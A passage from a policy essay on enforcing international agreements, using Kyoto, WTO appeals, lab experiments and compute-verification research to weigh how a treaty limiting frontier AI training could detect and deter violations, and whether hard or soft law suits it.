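Canada had promised to bring its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by the end of the decade they were about 17% above it. If 1990 emissions are 100, Canada was allowed 94 a year and was emitting 117, an excess of 23. The extra 30% would have raised what it owed to about 30 a year over a second period of the same length, reducing a new limit of 94 to 64.

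Canada never faced the Kyoto Protocol's penalty. In December 2011 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. The environment minister said that staying would have meant spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign permits.

Canada's exit exposed two defects in the penalty. A country could escape it by leaving, and one that stayed could offset what it owed by negotiating a generous limit for the next period. Other states did not have to help impose the penalty, and they could not impose it if the violator refused. *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* (2006) had criticised the mechanism years earlier, in an article about how hard it is to create sanctions that deter violations of environmental treaties. Its title refers to the temptation to leave punishment to others,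 a problem Kyoto avoided but did not solve.

The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch had some success with smaller matters. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because the country's system for measuring emissions was inadequate. Greece improved the system and recovered its rights within months. Several eastern European countries had similar experiences. These governments wanted to trade permits and could fix the problem cheaply.

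Almost every country that stayed bound by its Kyoto target met it, counting the permits that some bought, but much of the reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former communist countries after 1990 and from the 2008 financial crisis. The United States never joined. Canada is therefore the main case in which the penalty was tested on a government facing large costs, and it failed. Canada's case shows why the terms of withdrawal matter as much as the penalty, though one case can't show that such penalties always fail.

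### Trade rulings that nobody can appeal

International trade provides a rare example of a treaty whose enforcement weakened while its rules stayed the same. From 2017 the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear cases. A ruling can't become binding while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now stall the case indefinitely by appealing, which lawyers call "appealing into the void."

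Before 2019, by most counts, governments that lost World Trade Organization (WTO) cases eventually complied with the great majority of adopted rulings, though some took years. Since then, governments have appealed about thirty rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer has enough members to hear them. Indonesia appealed a ruling against its ban on nickel ore exports and kept the ban. The United States appealed rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. Members also filed fewer cases, between five and ten a year from 2020 to 2024, compared with an average of more than twenty a year up to 2019.

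Many governments avoided binding rulings when they could, including some that had complied with earlier ones. That is decent evidence that the prospect of authorised retaliation had been influencing them. The evidence is limited because cases that reach an appeal are unusually contentious, and because the United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body partly over existing objections to how its judges read the rules. Governments may also have filed fewer complaints because they saw less point in complaining, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many violations there were.

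The wider trade system held up better than would be expected if agreements always needed an enforcing body. For several years most members kept most of their tariffs within the agreed limits, even though a violator could now delay any penalty. The European Union, China and some other members set up a substitute appeal procedure among themselves, which suggests that they wanted enforcement and didn't need a universal body to get it.

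In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners far above its commitments. China retaliated within days without waiting for a ruling, and the two countries agreed to a truce in May. Most smaller partners negotiated instead of retaliating. A working Appellate Body would probably not have prevented this, since its rulings take years and the American government had already made its disapproval of them clear. But the episode fits Hathaway and Shapiro's concession that decentralised enforcement favours the strong.

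### Swords in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter can decide which groups face penalties. In the best-known ones, reported in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) asked whether people who share a resource can keep agreements without an outside power to enforce them. Field research had already suggested that they often can. An earlier conference version of the paper mentions fishers, irrigators and herders who monitor each other and punish those who break their commitments.

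In the main version of the experiment, eight students each received 25 tokens per round, which they could put into a safe market with a fixed return or into a shared resource. The resource paid well when the group invested little in it, but the return on every token fell as the group invested more. Each player did best by investing more than was good for the group, much as each crew in a fishery gains by catching too many fish.

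In some sessions the players could talk, either once or before every round. In others they could pay a small fee to impose a larger fine on another player. Some groups could do both. The researchers measured each group's profit as a share of the most it could have earned from the resource.

| What the players could do | Share of the possible profit | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
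| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

The experiments partly contradicted Hobbes's claim that agreements are useless without force behind them. Letting players talk, with no way to punish one another, more than doubled their profit. Fines without talking left players worse off than having neither, once the cost of the fines was counted, partly because some players used them for revenge. Fines became useful when the group had first agreed on what it expected of everyone, and they required no central authority because the players punished one another.

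The last row is weak support for letting parties choose their own penalties because it has the same selection problem: groups that vote for fines may be more cooperative to begin with. The row above it is a cleaner test. There, the power to punish raised the net profit to 67%, from 55% in groups that talked once and had no fines, which is a moderate gain. Each version involved only a few groups, so the exact figures are only rough.

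The experiment's rules also made punishment easier than it would be under an AI treaty. After every round, players learned what each of the others had done, so no one could hide cheating. No player could gain enough in one round to make fines irrelevant. The eight players were students with equal resources, so none could outspend the other seven combined.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

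Barrett and another economist, Astrid Dannenberg, studied whether fear of a catastrophe can substitute for a penalty. In their 2012 experiment, groups of ten players contributed chips to a common pool. If the total fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with each value equally likely.

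Most groups that knew the threshold contributed enough to avoid the catastrophe. When the threshold was uncertain, contributions fell sharply and the groups almost always failed. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made much less difference.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a chip costs a player €1, and each player loses €15 if the group falls short. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others have given 149, the last player can spend €1 to avoid losing €15, so no threat is needed. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it, so the player keeps the euro. The same chip is worth €1.50 to the ten players together, so they would all be better off if each gave one more, yet each has a reason not to.

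In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that cooperation recovered only when the uncertainty was quite small. They also had players review one another's pledges, as governments do under the Paris climate agreement. The reviews raised pledges more than contributions. That result fits the pooled study, in which transparency alone was not associated with any improvement.

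This weakens the hope that shared fear will keep an AI agreement together. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a model that humans could not control, and expert guesses differ by factors of a thousand or more. If B trains slightly above the limit, it may reasonably think it has added very little to the danger, and C may think the same the following month. Unlike students playing for €15, governments can talk for years, and they may be more cautious when lives are at stake. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the incentive than about how often real governments would act on it.

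The limit of 10²⁴ operations doesn't remove this incentive, because B can't infer from a treaty limit where the real danger begins. A penalty would at least give B a definite loss for exceeding the limit, provided that the other parties found out.

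## Whether violations of an AI agreement could be detected in time

Nobody can respond to a breach they don't know about. If B secretly trains above the limit, its legal obligation still stands, but A has no reason to halt chip sales, a council has nothing to rule on, and B keeps its good reputation. Gentler methods also depend on detection, since A can offer B's regulator technical help only after noticing a problem.

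A also has to find out about a violation early enough to stop B from benefiting. It takes time for inspectors to notice a violation, for somebody to decide that it is one, and for the response to take effect. These delays must add up to less than the time B needs to get what it wants from cheating. Otherwise B may reach the position in the earlier deterrence calculation where no later penalty can hurt it.

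A set of 4,000 chips needs only a week to pass 10²⁴ operations. If inspectors notice the run on the third day and a tribunal takes five days to rule, B will have crossed the limit before the ruling. Data centres take much longer to build. The fastest construction of a frontier site so far took around four months, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If A learns about the site during construction, it has months to ask questions. An agreement therefore gains most of its warning time by tracking chips and buildings before training starts.

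### Checking the sites that B declares

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), verifiers have to confirm that a country uses its declared chips as it says and has no large undeclared collection of chips elsewhere. The report describes six largely independent layers of verification, so a country would have to defeat several at once to avoid detection.

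Verification would start with records of chips and visits to data centres. A state would report how many chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would count them, compare the total with manufacturers' records, and install cameras to check that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think states could start such inspections immediately if they agreed to admit each other's inspectors. But counting chips doesn't show what they are computing.

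Inspectors could check for a hidden run by accounting for how B's chips were used. B would keep a log of every job. Over 30 days, 4,000 chips running at the rate of an H100 can perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors would have to confirm how about three-quarters of that capacity was used before they could rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations. Over a year, the same chips can perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Because B could pause a run and resume it later, inspectors would then have to account for 98% of the year's capacity.

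A state won't want to give another state its code and data to prove that its computing log is accurate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check the log without doing so. While the chips run, trusted hardware produces a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that matches only one set of code and data but doesn't reveal it. The state later sends the code and data to a neutral data centre that both states helped to build and guard. Computers there confirm that the material matches the string, test whether the computing job broke the rules, and give the other state only the result.

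The trusted hardware could be part of the AI chip or a separate device attached to the network cables. Some leading chips already have suitable security features, but nobody has shown that these would withstand attacks by a determined government. New on-chip features would take several years to reach a large share of the world's chips. States would also struggle to trust them, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think separate devices might take as little as several months of focused work, but Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one promising type before installation.

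| Method | What it could tell A | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records and inspections | How many chips B has declared, and whether they stay where they are | Could start at once if B admits inspectors |
| Security features in chips | What the chips computed | Some exist; versions that resist a state need research |
| Devices on network cables | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared job | At the pilot stage |
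| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the amount of work fits the log | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a secret project or a false log | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and unexplained purchases | Already in use, but hard for other states to check |

The methods that rely on people are closest to ready because they need no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also promise asylum to informants and their families. How well this worked would depend on how many people a violator's project needed and how loyal they were.

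Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make this possible. That work has begun, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes the engineering firm's own pilot, which uses network devices on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment and publish the results, including the failures.

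This is still far from monitoring a rival's largest data centres. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Their statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

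Inspectors can make up for some of the missing technology if B gives them more access. At the extreme, B could switch its chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. A complete shutdown is therefore easier to verify than a limit, but it would also stop B from using its existing models.

### Finding the sites that B doesn't declare

All of this helps only at sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever someone has enough chips to break the agreement, those chips must be under control. They divide the task into three sub-problems:

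- *Preventing escape from control* means making sure that monitored chips do no prohibited work.
- *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition* means making sure that newly made chips go only to monitored sites.
- *Detecting hidden capacity* means finding existing chips that nobody is monitoring.

They then ask how well the solutions work as the computation needed for a violation falls. The threshold at which a policy stops working is its *enforcement breaking point*.

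As the site needed for a violation gets smaller, inspectors first lose the ability to detect hidden computing capacity, because the site looks more like an ordinary commercial building and there are more buildings to check. Monitored chips don't become much harder to control, since inspectors can cut the power to a small site as well as a large one. New chips come from so few factories that states can track them individually, or halt production if tracking fails.

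Public data give some idea of how hard detection would be. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific facilities.

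A government would probably do better than 15%, because Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites. Its catalogue covers 96 data centres with a combined computing capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of about 157 megawatts each. B's building, with several thousand chips, might draw less than a twentieth of that average.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. That figure comes from one public analysis, in which an automated classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the 10-megawatt threshold applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not completely rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

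Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to investigate, but that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sensibly treats satellite images as one tool among several.

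What a hidden site could do depends heavily on the treaty's limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above totals ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the rate of an H100, hidden chips would reach these totals in the following times:

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
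| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

To break a limit of 10²⁷ operations within a year, state B would need to hide nearly 100,000 chips, and state A would have a fair chance of finding them. B could break a limit of 10²⁴ within a month at a site that satellites might miss. The stricter limit offers more protection if states comply, but it is much harder to police. Faster chips make violations of either limit harder to detect because B needs fewer of them.

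### How long before cheating pays

Crossing the limit doesn't immediately give B an advantage. Developers passed 10²⁴ operations years ago, so a model trained with slightly more would probably be weaker than many that already exist, even with today's training methods. If the model B wants would take 10²⁷ operations to train today, B would need about eight years with 10,000 hidden chips, which would give A plenty of time to find them.

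But as training methods improve, B will need fewer operations for the same result. Once the requirement falls by a factor of 100, the same 10,000 chips could train the model in 29 days. Estimates of progress differ on how soon that will happen.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until 10,000 chips could train the model in 29 days |
|---|---|
| 2.7 times | About 4.7 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |
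| 60 times | About 13 months |

The slowest rate comes from a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The middle rate is a best guess published in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times a year. The fastest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also drafted the November 2025 agreement.

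Such estimates are very uncertain because few models are suitable for comparison and developers often don't disclose how much computation they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but describes this method as quite unreliable.

An agreement might also slow algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes that help more at larger scales could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If much of the measured progress came from developers training ever larger models, a cap on training would hold back some further progress. But automated AI research could speed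 it up, since existing models could still look for better methods.

At the middle rate, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would remain a manageable threat to A for about two years. After that, A would have less than a month from the start of the run to notice it, get a ruling and stop it. Detection under past treaties has often taken far longer, including about six years for the illegal CFC-11 emissions.

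### Leaving the agreement openly

B might prefer to withdraw lawfully and train its model openly. Many treaties let a state leave because of extraordinary events if it warns the others first. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement limiting AI training, a figure he derives from how quickly a rival could build a data centre.

In his scenario, China and the members of NATO have signed the treaty, but some less advanced states have not. One of these outsiders gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a site. The signatories need to be free of the treaty before the outsider can catch up. Developers plan to build the fastest gigawatt-scale sites in 12 months, but one frontier facility was built in about four. If signatories had to give a year's notice to withdraw, the outsider could be training long before they were free to respond.

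Finke's four-month notice period mainly protects the state that wants to leave, whereas the 12 months in the November 2025 agreement protect the states that stay. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. It may also be too short for state A if state B leaves, because B could already have data centres that it uses for permitted work and could start a large run on the day its notice expired.

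Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. States able to track all chip production might come close to meeting that condition. They could at least anticipate an outsider's chip purchases, so they would have less need to withdraw quickly.

Finke also assumes that the great powers can't shut down each other's chips, as they could with shared hardware keys. Material penalties would then do little to deter them, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. Finke calls this the pessimistic case, but it may still be too optimistic about secret violations, which don't harm the violator's reputation. He also points out that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, which is uncertain.

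A withdrawal clause that requires four months' notice can help the other parties learn of a government's plans in advance. A government has a reason to give that notice if it would lose less respect by leaving lawfully than by cheating, and the other parties would be much better off with the warning than without it.

### Rules that an enforcer could act on

An enforcing body needs to be able to prove a violation while there is still time to stop it. Rules about chips meet both conditions best. If a treaty requires a country to register every large group of chips and keep it at a monitored site, inspectors can count the chips and cut the power before the country has trained anything. The main gap is chips sold before the treaty, some of which may be impossible to trace.

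Limits on large training runs are enforceable at declared sites if inspectors can confirm nearly all of the work there. At hidden sites, enforcement depends on how many chips a violation takes. A limit that is easy to enforce in 2027 could be nearly unenforceable by 2029, even if its wording stays the same.

Once B has finished training a model, an enforcer can do much less. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An order to delete a model might therefore be legally sound, but even if B obeyed it, B could not prove that it had kept no copy.

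Bans on research are even harder to enforce. Scher reports that developers came up with around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100s. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes more chips, so the later stages of research are easier to detect. Inspectors could also focus on people, since perhaps only tens of thousands have the skills to advance the frontier. A prosecutor with a good informant could convict an individual researcher, but inspectors could never certify that a country was doing no forbidden research.

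Rules on AI in weapons also face a political barrier. Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited even after five years of effort, because armed forces won't let rivals examine their equipment closely. Promises to contribute to a joint project are much easier to check, since the other members can see whether the money or chips have arrived.

These differences matter for A's dispute with B over the building. If the treaty only limits training, A has to prove what the chips inside have been computing. If the treaty also requires B to register the chips and admit inspectors, an unregistered chip is itself a breach. The treaty can also make refusing an inspection a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. An enforcer could then act within days, without first establishing whether B had trained a forbidden model.

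## What each view implies for hard law and soft law on AI

A and B could put the same training limit and inspections into either a treaty (hard law) or a joint statement (soft law). A treaty usually takes longer and needs more support at home, so negotiators have to decide whether it is worth the extra effort. Their answer depends partly on which of the three claims about enforcement they accept.

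### The lawyer's test

Whether an international agreement is legally binding depends on whether the states that made it intended to be legally bound. Its title doesn't settle the matter. In 2017 the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya was a treaty. In 2025 it decided that the Bata Convention, which Gabon had invoked against Equatorial Guinea, was not a treaty with the force of law between the two states.

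Intention here is judged from the text and the circumstances, not from what a minister privately had in mind. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about taking their territorial dispute to the International Court of Justice. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to conclude a treaty. The Court ruled in 1994 that the minutes were a treaty because they listed commitments both governments had accepted.

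The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is now trying to make this test easier to apply. In June, Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions from the Commission's drafting committee in *Non-legally binding international agreements*. They cover written agreements that do not "as such" create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. A clause saying that the agreement isn't legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. Without one, a lawyer has to weigh all the available evidence together, including how the states behaved afterwards.

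The committee disagreed about how much weight to give the clause. Some members thought it should create a presumption that the agreement is non-binding. Others worried that states could then write binding commitments and escape them with one sentence. If states A and B declare that their statement creates no legal obligations, but another paragraph sends disputes about it to arbitration, the committee's approach would require a court to consider both provisions. The Commission still has to work out which other signs of intention matter, and Fife expects it to take them up next year.

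The project aims to help states tell soft law from hard law, according to commentary from the ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre. It won't turn one into the other. But the Commission's first report to the United Nations on the subject noted that a non-binding agreement can still have legal effects. For example, if A and B issued a joint statement that successive jobs count as one training run, a tribunal could use it to interpret their treaty in the dispute over B's three jobs, even though the statement was not binding.

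### A scale instead of a test

Many political scientists use "hard" and "soft" differently. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) rates agreements on three dimensions. *Obligation* is how firmly the agreement binds its parties, *precision* is how clearly it specifies what they must do, and *delegation* is how much authority it gives third parties, such as courts and agencies, to interpret and apply the rules. An agreement is hard if it is high on all three, and it becomes softer as any of them weakens.

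On this scale, the treaty between A and B could be legally binding and still fairly soft. Delegation is low if a body only arranges consultations, moderate if it monitors compliance or gives non-binding rulings, and high if it is a court with power to decide cases.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ operations and no agency | High | High | Low |
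| Joint statement with the same limit | Low | High | Low |
| Treaty requiring "responsible" AI development, with a court | High | Low | High |
| The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | Low | High | Moderate |

The Iran deal shows why it helps to separate the dimensions. The Obama administration described it as a set of political commitments, and nobody signed it. Yet it specified how many centrifuges Iran could run and how much enriched uranium it could keep, and international inspectors checked compliance. The legally binding part came from a Security Council resolution. The United States did not break a treaty when it left in 2018, though critics could accuse it of wrecking a working agreement.

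In *The Redundancy of Soft Law* (1996), the Dutch lawyer Jan Klabbers argued that a rule can be more or less precise, important or far-reaching, but not more or less binding. A court asked whether someone has broken a legal obligation must answer yes or no. Klabbers also argued that courts faced with supposed soft law either apply it as law or set it aside, so they have no use for a category between law and non-law.

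Legal obligation does not come in degrees. A vague treaty is still binding, and a state that breaks it commits a legal wrong. Calling the treaty soft could lead a government to think it has more freedom than it does. But agreements do vary in how precise they are and how much authority they delegate, and both affect how they work. A state can't prove a breach of a duty to develop AI "responsibly" as easily as a breach of a numerical limit. The scale from hard to soft law is a useful description of how states design agreements, as long as nobody uses it to decide whether those states are legally bound.

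Klabbers goes further and doubts that states can make serious promises to each other without being legally bound by them. The Commission's draft conclusions, however, assume that states can do this if they make their intention clear.

### If enforcement is part of what makes a rule law

Someone who holds the constitutive claim can't accept the test of intention. On their view, if B faces no enforcement, its treaty with A is soft law, whatever A and B call it and even if both legislatures approve it. Austin would class both the treaty and the joint statement as "positive international morality". Kleinfeld, who treats law as a matter of degree, would rank the treaty somewhat higher because both governments consented to it as law.

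On this view, negotiators who want hard law should spend less time on ratification and more on the consequences of a breach. A treaty that let other states cut off B's chip supply might qualify as hard law, depending on whether the theory allows enforcement by other states or requires a central body. A joint statement would not become law just because A threatened to retaliate. For Kleinfeld, a legal rule must create the power that A uses, and a threat made outside the agreement doesn't meet that condition.

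The constitutive view sorts actual agreements awkwardly. It would class most human rights and environmental treaties as soft law, alongside summit communiqués, although governments treat them very differently. Governments have legal advisers review treaties line by line because they expect to be obliged to do what the treaties say. The constitutive view can explain why those advisers might later be disappointed, but not why governments have them review the text so carefully.

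### If penalties are needed in practice

If the claim of practical necessity is right, legal form matters less than incentives. In the earlier deterrence calculation, A had two periods to detect B's secret training, or three if B would also lose other governments' trust. A treaty gives A the extra period if B would lose that trust by breaking a treaty but not by breaking a joint statement. But a joint statement would still deter B if its inspectors could find the training run within two periods, whereas a treaty would not if its parties needed four periods to find it.

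Hard law can even leave both states worse off, because trade sanctions usually hurt both, whereas a fine moves money from one party to another. Suppose a violation would cause A and B a combined loss of 10, and there is a 30% chance of one under a joint statement. A treaty with sanctions lowers the chance to 20%, but if a violation still occurs, the sanctions add a combined loss of 8. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 under the statement and 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 under the treaty, so they should prefer the statement.

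The comparison reverses when violations are harmful enough. If a violation does 100 units of harm instead of 10, the expected loss is 30 under the statement and 21.6 under the treaty. In this example, the treaty is better whenever a violation does more than 16 units of harm. People who fear a catastrophe therefore have good reason to accept expensive penalties, provided the penalties deter. If B expects to be beyond the reach of penalties by the time anybody responds, the treaty may do little to lower the chance of a violation while still adding the cost of sanctions.

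So a believer in practical necessity would judge an AI agreement mainly by how quickly the parties could discover a breach and what they would then do. Legal form is one of several factors that affect both. It may make a breach more damaging to B's reputation, or give inspectors a clearer right to enter a site, but it can't make up for inspections that don't happen.

### If enforcement only sometimes helps

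On the contingent view, hard law has a distinct effect even without a penalty, because A has a legal claim against B only if B has broken a treaty.

A's lawful responses to a breach by B depend on whether the AI limit is in a treaty or only in a joint statement. If it is in a treaty, suspending B's landing rights under a separate treaty may be a lawful countermeasure. If it is only in a joint statement, B has broken no legal duty, and A would violate international law by suspending those rights. A would lose only the responses that are unlawful unless they count as countermeasures, but those might be the ones B cares about most.

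Soft law can also gain legal force when states write it into their own laws. The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators and central banks, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold. The standards aren't legally binding, but many countries have made them law, and a bank that ignores those laws can lose its licence. States could do the same with a shared compute threshold. This would probably work for a state's private companies, which have to oby its regulator. It would give other states little protection if that state's government wanted a frontier model for itself and could rewrite its own rules.

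A treaty would give opponents of such a project a somewhat stronger case than a joint statement would. When the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the missile treaty, senators could point to the text they had approved. A legislature that had never voted on a joint statement would have a weaker claim to insist on how it should be interpreted.

### Why governments choose soft law

Governments often avoid hard law, which may seem strange if it creates responsibility with no obvious drawback. Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the International Law Commission, told his colleagues that states increasingly use non-binding agreements because they are flexible.

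Governments can often agree on soft law much faster than on hard law. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. The two governments removed thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty, at a time when the Soviet Union was falling apart and a slow negotiation might have failed. But they didn't agree to any inspections, so when American officials later complained that Russia hadn't carried out everything it promised, they had no right to go and check.

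Soft law is easier to keep secret than a treaty. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, members must register their treaties with the United Nations, which publishes them. A state can't rely on an unregistered treaty before the International Court of Justice or any other UN organ. Non-binding agreements don't have to be registered under this rule. Two governments might want to keep the details of an AI agreement private if they would show how many chips each side had or how monitoring could fail. But other states can't hold a government to a promise they have never seen. Domestic law may also limit secrecy. Since 2023, American law has required the executive to send Congress the texts of significant non-binding agreements, except those made under military or intelligence authorities.

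Frontier AI gives governments a particularly strong reason to want rules they can revise. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of ten each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to 10²³ after one year to cover models with the same capability. Two leaders could change a joint statement in an afternoon, whereas amending a treaty often means ratifying it again. But a treaty can allow some changes without new ratification. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party. A and B could do the same by putting the compute threshold in an annex with its own amendment procedure.

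When choosing between hard and soft law, American negotiators probably think most about ratification. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting to support it. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but in 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. A president who expects such a defeat may settle for a joint statement.

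This explanation is incomplete, because a president can also make internationally binding agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress approved the 1972 missile freeze by an ordinary joint resolution, for example. If the United States chooses a non-binding statement when it could use this route, it may want to remain free to change its policy.

An American negotiator who insists on soft law may sincerely want a lasting agreement but lack the votes for hard law, or may want an easy way out. The other side can't easily tell which, so insisting on soft law is weak evidence of bad faith.

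Soft law can undermine hard law as well as prepare the way for it. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) lists three possible relationships between the two in its title: alternatives, complements and antagonists. When powerful states disagree about what the rules should be, one of them can promote a non-binding declaration to weaken a treaty it dislikes. For example, a government opposed to any limit on training could support a vague statement on "responsible" AI and then argue that the statement already covers the subject.

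### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which it calls the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Early signatories included the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not take part in drafting it.

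The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and then only for those that have ratified. A year after the signing ceremony, no signatory had done so. By contrast, the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding 2023 statement on AI risks, took effect politically on the day governments announced it.

A party to the convention must make sure that its use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must report on its progress within two years of joining and periodically after that. A conference of the parties discusses how the convention is working, while each country supervises compliance at home. Parties that disagree about its meaning are to negotiate or find another peaceful solution. The convention does not create its own court or penalties.

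The convention is hard law by the lawyer's test for any state that has ratified it, once it is in force. It has high obligation but rather low precision and delegation on Abbott and Snidal's scale. It also barely addresses A's problem with B. It doesn't cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use. B could therefore comply fully while training a model with 10²⁶ operations in a military data centre.

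### Summit declarations and United Nations resolutions

In November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and said they would work together to understand the risks. They did not commit to limiting training, and they set up no process for complaints about signatories that stopped cooperating.

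Later summits produced more statements, but the signatories varied. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a declaration that China supported. A state that does not sign a declaration gives up very little and can rejoin the talks at the next meeting. This makes it easy to bring rivals together, but a signature is weak evidence of what a government is willing to sacrifice.

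The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, with more than 120 co-sponsors. It calls for safe and trustworthy AI and encourages domestic regulation. *The UN General Assembly Adopts US Led Resolution* points out that the resolution sets goals and principles but does not create rules or start work on a binding instrument.

These documents could still influence a later agreement by giving negotiators common definitions and a sense of which risks everyone recognizes. We can't tell from their record so far whether soft law can restrain frontier training, because governments haven't tried to use it that way.

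### The understandings between the United States and China

In Lima in late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding commitment on AI, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached up to that point. They had also begun official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. A treaty would have bound the next administration too, though it could not have ensured that new officials took the meetings seriously.

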